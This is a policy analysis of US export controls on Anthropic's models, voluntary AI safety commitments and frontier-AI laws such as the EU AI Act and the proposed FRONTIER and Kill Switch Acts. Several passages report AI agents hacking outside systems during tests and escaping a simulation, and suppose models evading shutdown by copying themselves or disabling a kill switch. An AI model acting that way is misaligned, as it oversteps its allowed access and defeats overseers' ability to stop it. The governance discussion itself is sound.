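In June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models but only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. On its own, this difference in treatment is weak evidence of favouritism. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, which had a reported flaw, and had refused to withdraw it. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, and it agreed to the limit.

OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, is less famous but makes a better comparison. OpenAI released it on 22 June, while Anthropic could not give Mythos 5 to any foreigner without a licence. The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI announced wider partnerships with organisations in countries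 including France, Japan and South Korea. The White House did not respond when Axios asked about the release.

Nine days earlier, an official had defended the controls on Anthropic by saying that no other model reached the level of Mythos. The CyberGym scores cast doubt on this claim but don't disprove it, because CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, which is easier than finding a new one and building an attack around it. Still, the government treated two models with similar scores on a relevant test very differently and did not explain why.

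Politics is one possible explanation. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic publicly, and a federal judge later found that they had retaliated against it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused the company in October 2025 of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win regulation that served its interests. The Information reported in June that the government was unlikely to extend the controls to other developers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

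Sacks denied that the controls had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that officials acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials may have had a security reason that did not apply to OpenAI. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

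The government's other actions do not fit a simple campaign against Anthropic. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in the spring, while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, while that case continued. Within days of the GPT-5.5-Cyber update, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so OpenAI did not escape restrictions for long. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman considers several explanations for the directive and concludes that the public may never know which was decisive.

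Even if Anthropic's refusal fully explains the difference, officials would still have restricted a company for how it responded to them, with no published rule on what response they required. A cooperative company with a dangerous model could then get better treatment than a stubborn company with a safer one.

### Amazon as investor and informant

Amazon told the government about the flaw in Fable 5 despite having a large stake in Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion since 2023 and planned to put in up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic also trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. A shutdown would hurt Amazon's investment, so its warning is more credible than a competitor's would be.

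But Amazon had other interests too. It sells its own AI models, and a cyberattack could harm many of its cloud customers. It had been a member of Project Glasswing from the start, so it knew Anthropic's strongest models well. Nothing in the public record shows that Amazon wanted the models shut down. Its researchers told Anthropic about the flaw first, and Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected export controls to follow.

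Axios did not name the other companies that called officials before the directive. If some were Anthropic's competitors, they had an interest in the outcome. A competitor's warning can still be correct, so officials should want to hear it. Officials could ask anyone who reports a flaw to disclose any financial interest, then give the developer the evidence and a short time to answer. Anthropic says the first call in June came with no such evidence.

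### What evidence of capture would look like

| Possible sign | What is known | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find a serious flaw, but the model goes on sale unchanged | Little, since CAISI stopped publishing its reviews | Officials had no power to stop the release |
| One company's models wait longer than another's | Anthropic and OpenAI had different restrictions in June, but no list of later reviews is public | The flaws or the companies' responses differed |
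| Staff move between CAISI and the companies it tests | The department briefly chose Burns as director, but no count of moves is public | Few people elsewhere have the right experience |
| Someone outside the testing team changes a finding | Critics fear this but have cited no case | The first version contained a mistake |

None of these signs would be enough alone. Delays in particular mean little without the test results, because a model with worse flaws should wait longer. If one company's model had six serious flaws and waited 5 days, while another's had two and waited 25 days, officials would need to explain the difference. But an outsider who saw only the dates might assume that the second model was more dangerous.

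Somebody with access to the files could check for these patterns without making the files public. The Commerce Department's inspector general could audit CAISI, much as yearly audits checked Britain's Huawei centre, and would need to ask about calls from the White House as well as from the companies.

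## Do companies and governments keep these promises?

Researchers who can't see CAISI's files can compare AI companies' promises with what the companies publish about themselves. By that measure, companies could document about half of their 2023 promises to the White House, and most signatories of a 2024 pledge eventually published the safety policy it required. Much less is public about Anthropic's promises of June 2026. The government has reversed several of its positions since 2023.

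### The White House commitments of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed, using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company shares information with the government or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only material the company had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled any disagreements.

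The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed a year after the first companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated media | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
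| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weight security has two figures because the paper gives Palantir zero in the introduction and full marks in the detailed table. The watermarking score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Google and Microsoft had also pledged in 2023 to share information, but CAISI didn't announce testing agreements with them until May 2026, so the pledge alone was apparently not enough to earn credit.

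A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 answers. The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything, since a company gets the same credit for something it would have done anyway.

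### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

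When that deadline arrived, most of the companies had not done everything they had promised, according to a report by the Midas Project, a watchdog group (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Compliance improved later. After four more companies had signed, bringing the number of signatories to twenty, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Two of the six, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework in summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety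 Index* (2026).

Safety reports on individual models have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations may be sincere, but they show how a company can limit a promise by deciding which releases the promise covers.

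A company can also rewrite its own framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders have to compare successive versions to tell whether a revised threshold is weaker, stricter or just clearer.

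The institute's index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades come from seven reviewers and measure safety practices in general, so they are weak evidence of whether companies keep their promises. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department.

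### Has Anthropic kept its June promises?

Companies could release models without signing the promises of 2023 and 2024, and those that signed would not lose any permission by breaking them. The same is true of the Joint Commitment of September 2026. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was closer to an exchange of promises for permission, but it ended with the general release in July. Anthropic's June promises are therefore the main test of whether a company is more likely to keep its word when it has received permission in return.

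Anthropic retrained its classifier before the controls ended. Its other promises came due afterwards, as did the unfinished drug trials and the lapsed telecom assurances.

| Promise | Public evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for government testers | In September officials asked to test new models before the British did | Whether they finished the tests, and what they found |
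| Reports of jailbreaks and misuse | Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers | What it passed on to officials |
| Research teams and computing power | Anthropic's statement of 30 June, which gives no amounts or dates | How much it has supplied |
| A common industry standard | A draft in July and an industry proposal in November | Whether companies and officials will use it |

The evidence on testing is indirect. According to Kelly, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers suggests that officials expected to examine such models themselves, but it does not show that they did so before these launches. CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews.

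When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it opened its reporting channel on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures help Anthropic learn about jailbreaks, but it promised to pass the significant ones on to the government.

Outside researchers may also have little influence over what Anthropic does with their reports. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for many developers. In its experience, developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act.

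The common standard has made the most visible progress. By 3 July Anthropic had published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on the four criteria that Anthropic had proposed in June and adds up the scores to get a level, which the reviewer can then raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it is rated 0 regardless of its other scores.

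Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This rule would have helped Anthropic in June, because the flaw that took Fable 5 offline would probably have rated 0 based on the company's own test results. A rating therefore depends heavily on who compares the model with other models.

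*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks like the one security teams use for software flaws. The forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its proposal is good evidence that work on a shared standard continued after Anthropic got its models back, but it does not yet show that any company has handled a jailbreak differently because of the standard.

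### The government's own record

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' voluntary commitments remained in place. The Biden administration had called those commitments a bridge to regulation, but after the revocation there was no date for regulation to replace them.

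Officials also changed the purpose of the testing centre. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he said national security would no longer serve as a pretext for regulation. A year later he cited national security when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He could answer that the danger in 2026 was real, but he published too little evidence for outsiders to judge.

The June directive imposed a licence requirement ten days after the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing. The directive did not break the order's terms, but a developer that had taken the disclaimer as a statement of policy had good reason to feel misled. Chatham House wrote that the government was regulating powerful AI "in a way that it previously indicated it wouldn't".

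The best defence of the directive is that officials learned of the flaw between those dates, from Amazon's chief executive. A government that could never change course after such a warning would be dangerous. This defence is weaker for another policy change that month. On 5 June, according to Chatham House, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. The Pentagon had accepted such restrictions in a contract with Anthropic the year before, and some policy experts saw the 5 June directive as a response to the legal battle that followed that contract.

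Officials kept some of their promises. The June order gave them 60 days to work out how to identify covered models, and the White House announced the finished framework 62 days after the signing. The Commerce Department lifted its controls once it had accepted Anthropic's promises. But the White House did not say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), an article in the trade publication DIGITIMES. Without an announced start date or a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following the framework.

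The government also promised much less than Anthropic did. Reporters who saw Lutnick's letters quoted no promise to leave the company's later models alone, and he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. If he did, Anthropic could hardly call it a breach.

### What makes a promise last

A company that considers only its own profits will keep a promise as long as

cost of keeping it < chance that someone notices a breach × loss if they do

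Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting misuse costs a developer $2 million a year, and that officials who noticed a breach would delay its next launch, costing it $30 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the company saves money by stopping the reports. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $6 million, so it saves money by continuing them. Companies have other reasons to keep promises, such as their employees' convictions and their fear of a disaster.

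A developer has more to lose by breaking a promise when it deals with the government repeatedly, because if it deceives CAISI about one model, it will still need the centre's cooperation on the next. This may be why the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after a new president took office and the centre was renamed.

Publicity raises the chance that someone will notice a broken promise. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are large and closely watched, averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, while the other companies averaged 41%. This is weak evidence that publicity helps, since the members may have had more money or better practices to begin with. Anthropic makes checking easier with a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

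Buyers can give companies a financial reason to keep their promises. All 16 companies in the study described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations. If large customers asked for those evaluations before buying, more companies would probably publish them.

Fear of stricter rules also encourages companies to keep their promises, especially when the rules have a deadline. The Future of Life Institute observed that five leading developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

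Competition makes promises harder to keep, because a company that pauses a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. This helps to explain why developers weakened their pledges to pause. Elections can remove the officials who asked for a promise, and their successors may want something else. A few executives can also end a promise by changing their minds. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. It could not tell who at Google DeepMind was able to stop a release without the executives' agreement.

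### The arrangements in force in December 2026

Of these promises, government testing before release looks the most durable. Companies get expert help and officials' goodwill, officials see new models early, and each launch gives both sides a reason to continue. But either side can withdraw, and the centre that does the testing is small and has lost several leaders.

Companies should keep to the August framework while the current officials remain, because those officials would notice if a major developer launched a closed model without offering it for review. Officials are less certain to keep to the limits on them, because a developer whose review ran too long might stay silent to protect its next launch. A new president could also revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

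Outsiders can check whether companies meet the Joint Commitment's first deadlines, on 31 December, but a company that misses them doesn't lose permission to release models. The record of the 2023 commitments suggests that the signatories will take the publicly visible steps on time and put less effort into controls that outsiders can't inspect. Competition may also weaken the agreement, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

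Anthropic's settlement has the strongest penalty, since the Commerce Department could restrict the company's models again. The settlement also depends heavily on Lutnick. A successor could forget the promises or enforce Lutnick's version of them, which is broader than Anthropic's.

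## Would formal regulation do better?

A statute would bind Anthropic even if a new commerce secretary forgot the company's promises. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed others. The duties in these laws are public, and a company can contest a penalty in court. But the laws took years to write or have yet to pass, and several would not clearly cover a flaw like the one in Fable 5.

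### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. Developers must assess the risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

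The Act also leaves room for bargaining. Under Article 93, the Commission can hold talks with a developer before it demands changes. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The result resembles Anthropic's settlement, except that the Act defines who may accept the promise and its legal force.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and creates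 an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a comparable law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before a release.

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model by its release and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. The top tier begins at $10 billion in AI spending and $5 billion in revenue.

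The yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own framework, so it would have the same weakness as the audits in the Joint Commitment. Top-tier companies would therefore also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

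The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials imposed such a restriction any other way, a developer could ask a court to stop it. But the limit might not have blocked the June directive, because Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the bill did not change export controls.

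The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), came out the same day. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, sponsors introduced it after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Semafor adds that a capable model might avoid being shut down by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch.

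The Kill Switch Act might not cover the incident that prompted it, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached another company's network, but the bill does not define structured testing.

| Law | By the time of release | After release | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
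| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, documentation | Reports of serious incidents, continued work on risks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each model | Incident reports, usually within 15 days | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | New York's attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
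| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Report on each model; a framework for larger developers | Incident reports within 72 hours; audits for larger developers | Commerce Department and attorneys general | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Ability to shut the model down | Incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |

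In September the FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November three House members announced an outline for another law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

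### What can go wrong with formal rules

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. If the FRONTIER Act took effect on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Developers would not have to publish their frameworks until January 2028, by which time several generations of models could have been released and replaced. Some parts of the bill would apply from the start, including the emergency power and the duty to publish a report on each new model.

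Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that formal review before release can coexist with rapid development, citing the more than 700 large models that had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025. But much of the Chinese testing concerns what chatbots say about politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a careful test of hacking ability would take.

Thresholds can also go out of date. Suppose it takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with a dangerous skill, and a better method then cuts this by three-quarters. The next such model needs 5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and the FRONTIER Act's. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review the federal threshold every two years, but would allow the department only to raise it. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud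 prices, so a model could stop being covered just because computing got cheaper, though the bill does require officials to update the definition every year.

The June order avoids this problem because it defines covered models by what they can do. But nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone tests it.

Compliance costs are usually hardest on smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act's tiers should help, since a startup would not have to pay for audits. Graylin and Rosenwasser support domestic regulation but concede that heavy rules can protect established companies. They cite Europe's shortage of frontier developers as a warning, though they also blame a lack of venture capital.

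A permanent agency can be captured as easily as CAISI can. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own verifier, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client might go easy on it. As a protection, verifiers would have to be independent of the industry and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. But they would be immune from most lawsuits, and the public could not get their reports through the Freedom of Information Act.

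A statute would not keep politics out either. The commerce secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security before issuing an emergency order but could overrule any objection. Lutnick, who signed the June directive, would hold this power if the bill passed while he was in office.

Every law has gaps, and developers' lawyers will look for them. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents had hacked outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to such testing, according to The Next Web. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on sale but not testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether an agent's actions after it escapes a simulation still count as part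 of the test. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap in the United States by covering companies' internal use of their models.

The timing of the investigations also suggests that enforcement may lag behind model releases. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in May, and a decision on any fine will probably come long after OpenAI has replaced the models involved.

A federal law may override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has no end date. If a later administration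 enforced it weakly, the states could not compensate with their own rules in these areas.

### Three positions on licensing

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. These limits would apply whichever legal authority officials used, closing the loophole for export controls. The think tank calls the two House bills early attempts at such a system.

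According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding pre-release tests modelled on drug approval, with a government power to block unsafe models. A coalition of advocacy groups also wants government-set standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the coalition wrote that the recent voluntary agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It wants states to be free to exceed federal standards, so it would object to the part of the FRONTIER Act that restricts this.

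Opponents of licensing think people should not need permission to release software. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has argued since *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. When Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, called for an "FDA for AI", several critics objected, and the administration retreated.

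The newsletter Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* argues that the June directive is worse than a licensing agency because the government gave no public explanation for it. It points out that every model, like all software, will have flaws that need patching, and predicts that developers who fear a sudden shutdown will release models more slowly. It says Anthropic will probably use the episode to promote licensing. Even so, it calls for Congress to pass a statute that sets clear standards and is administered by civilian officials.

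The argument about patching is strongest for a model on the developer's own servers, where a repair reaches every user at once. It is weaker for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the flawed copy. A patch also can't undo an attack that has already happened.

The White House prefers voluntary review and points to the June order, which rejected mandatory licensing. Supporters say that voluntary cooperation encourages innovation and lets oversight change with the technology, according to *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) by BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry. The nonprofit replies that review only helps the government and the company understand a risk, and that holding a company to account also requires published standards and independent evaluation. It recommends independent self-regulation, the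 kind of service it provides, and notes that courts often use voluntary standards to judge whether a company behaved reasonably.

*Out of Control* and the Center for American Progress both want a public statute and object to secret decisions. They differ mainly over whether officials should be able to hold back a model before it has done harm. Whether they should depends partly on whether tests can reliably identify a dangerous model, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed how far two competent teams can disagree about the same flaw.

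### One weak safeguard under three systems

Suppose a developer launches a model, and three days later outside researchers show that a simple trick makes it write working attack code. No attacker has used the trick yet, and the developer says other models can do the same.

Under an informal bargain, officials could call the developer that afternoon and ask it to withdraw the model. They would need no particular evidence and could ask for anything from a new classifier to a list of customers. If the developer agreed, there would be no government decision for it to appeal. If it refused, officials might impose an export control, which courts can barely review. A cooperative developer could release its model again within days, but nobody could say in advance what would satisfy the officials.

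Under the EU's AI Act, the developer would have a duty to reduce the risk, so it should start a repair without waiting for instructions. It might not have to report the flaw, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. The Commission could ask for documents, test the model and then require the developer to repair or withdraw it. The Act sets no deadline that would force the Commission to act within hours or days, and the process would probably take at least weeks. The developer could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

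Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict the model on 4 March with a provisional order. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the flaw, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger was too imminent. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

The developer could ask for a hearing the same day and would get a decision by 3 April. The order would then expire on 10 April unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Even without a hearing, the provisional order would end by 18 April. A judge could consider ordinary objections only after a final order. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under this bill could still end before any court reviewed it. A quicker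 route for the developer would be to apply to have the order lifted, with an answer due within 14 days.

| | Informal bargain | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any officials with leverage | European Commission | Commerce secretary |
| How fast | Within hours | Probably weeks or longer | The same day, in an emergency |
| On what evidence | Whatever persuades them | Documents and tests | A preliminary finding, then a full written one |
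| What appeal | None against a request | EU courts | A hearing, then a federal court |
| When it ends | When officials are satisfied | When the developer has fixed the problem | After 45 days, unless a final order follows |

The secretary would also have to show a catastrophic risk, not just a weak safeguard. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Code that exploits a few minor bugs would not qualify. The developer's point about other models might help it, because the bill covers help with cyberweapons only if that help "is not publicly available". But a separate clause excludes public information only when it comes from something other than a general-purpose AI model, so the two sides could argue for weeks over whether help from a Chinese chatbot counts as publicly available.

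The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply. Homeland Security could act only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths. Any order it issued would have no expiry date.

In an emergency, officials could use the FRONTIER Act's power about as quickly as they could phone a developer, and the developer could contest it much more easily than an informal request. The bill would give officials no emergency power over a flaw that is worrying but not catastrophic, so they might return to making informal requests by phone. It also would not require the developer to tell them about a jailbreak that has caused no harm, because that is not on its list of critical incidents. Anthropic's informal promise to report significant jailbreaks goes further than the bill. Informal bargains would therefore probably continue under a statute, mostly over less serious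 risks.

Emergency powers also work badly if nobody has prepared to use them. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes both the federal proposals and California's recommendations of November 2026 on this point, asking what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone had tested the procedure. The FRONTIER Act clearly specifies who could order a shutdown, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending".

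### How to make a bargain more accountable

Officials could improve the next bargain without waiting for Congress. They could start by writing one text that both sides sign, so that Lutnick and Anthropic would not have different versions of the same duty. A useful term would be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "The developer will tell CAISI about any jailbreak rated 3 or higher within 72 hours, until 30 June 2027." But a company may promise less if the terms are precise enough for someone to prove a breach.

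The signed text should be public, except for details that would help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires the secretary to describe and justify each redaction in a final order. Officials could adopt the same practice for bargains now.

Both the restriction and the company's promises need an end date. If a restriction expires after 45 days, officials have to produce better evidence or allow the release. An end date on the promises lets both sides drop terms that turned out to be useless. But frequent renewals also give officials repeated chances to ask for unrelated favours, so a renewal should cover only the original risk.

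Equal treatment is harder because no two models are the same. Officials could still publish the reason for each restriction and apply the same restriction to any other model that the reason covers. If they paused one model because it scored above a certain level on a hacking test, they would have to pause a competitor's model with the same score or explain why not. In June, officials would have had to explain why they treated Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber very differently when the two had similar scores.

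Disputes should go to someone who did not negotiate the bargain. This could be a hearing officer from another department who has a security clearance and technical advisers. The officer would have 14 days to decide whether the evidence supported the restriction. The White House could require agencies to follow the decision unless the president overruled it in writing. A reviewer whom the president can dismiss is less independent than a judge, but the developer would at least get a decision while its model was still offline.

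Finally, officials should turn recurring terms into rules, starting by publishing a draft for comment. The Commerce Department could put some terms about foreign access into its export regulations. A general duty to submit models for testing would require an act of Congress, and a public record of past bargains would inform legislators better than the companies' own accounts.
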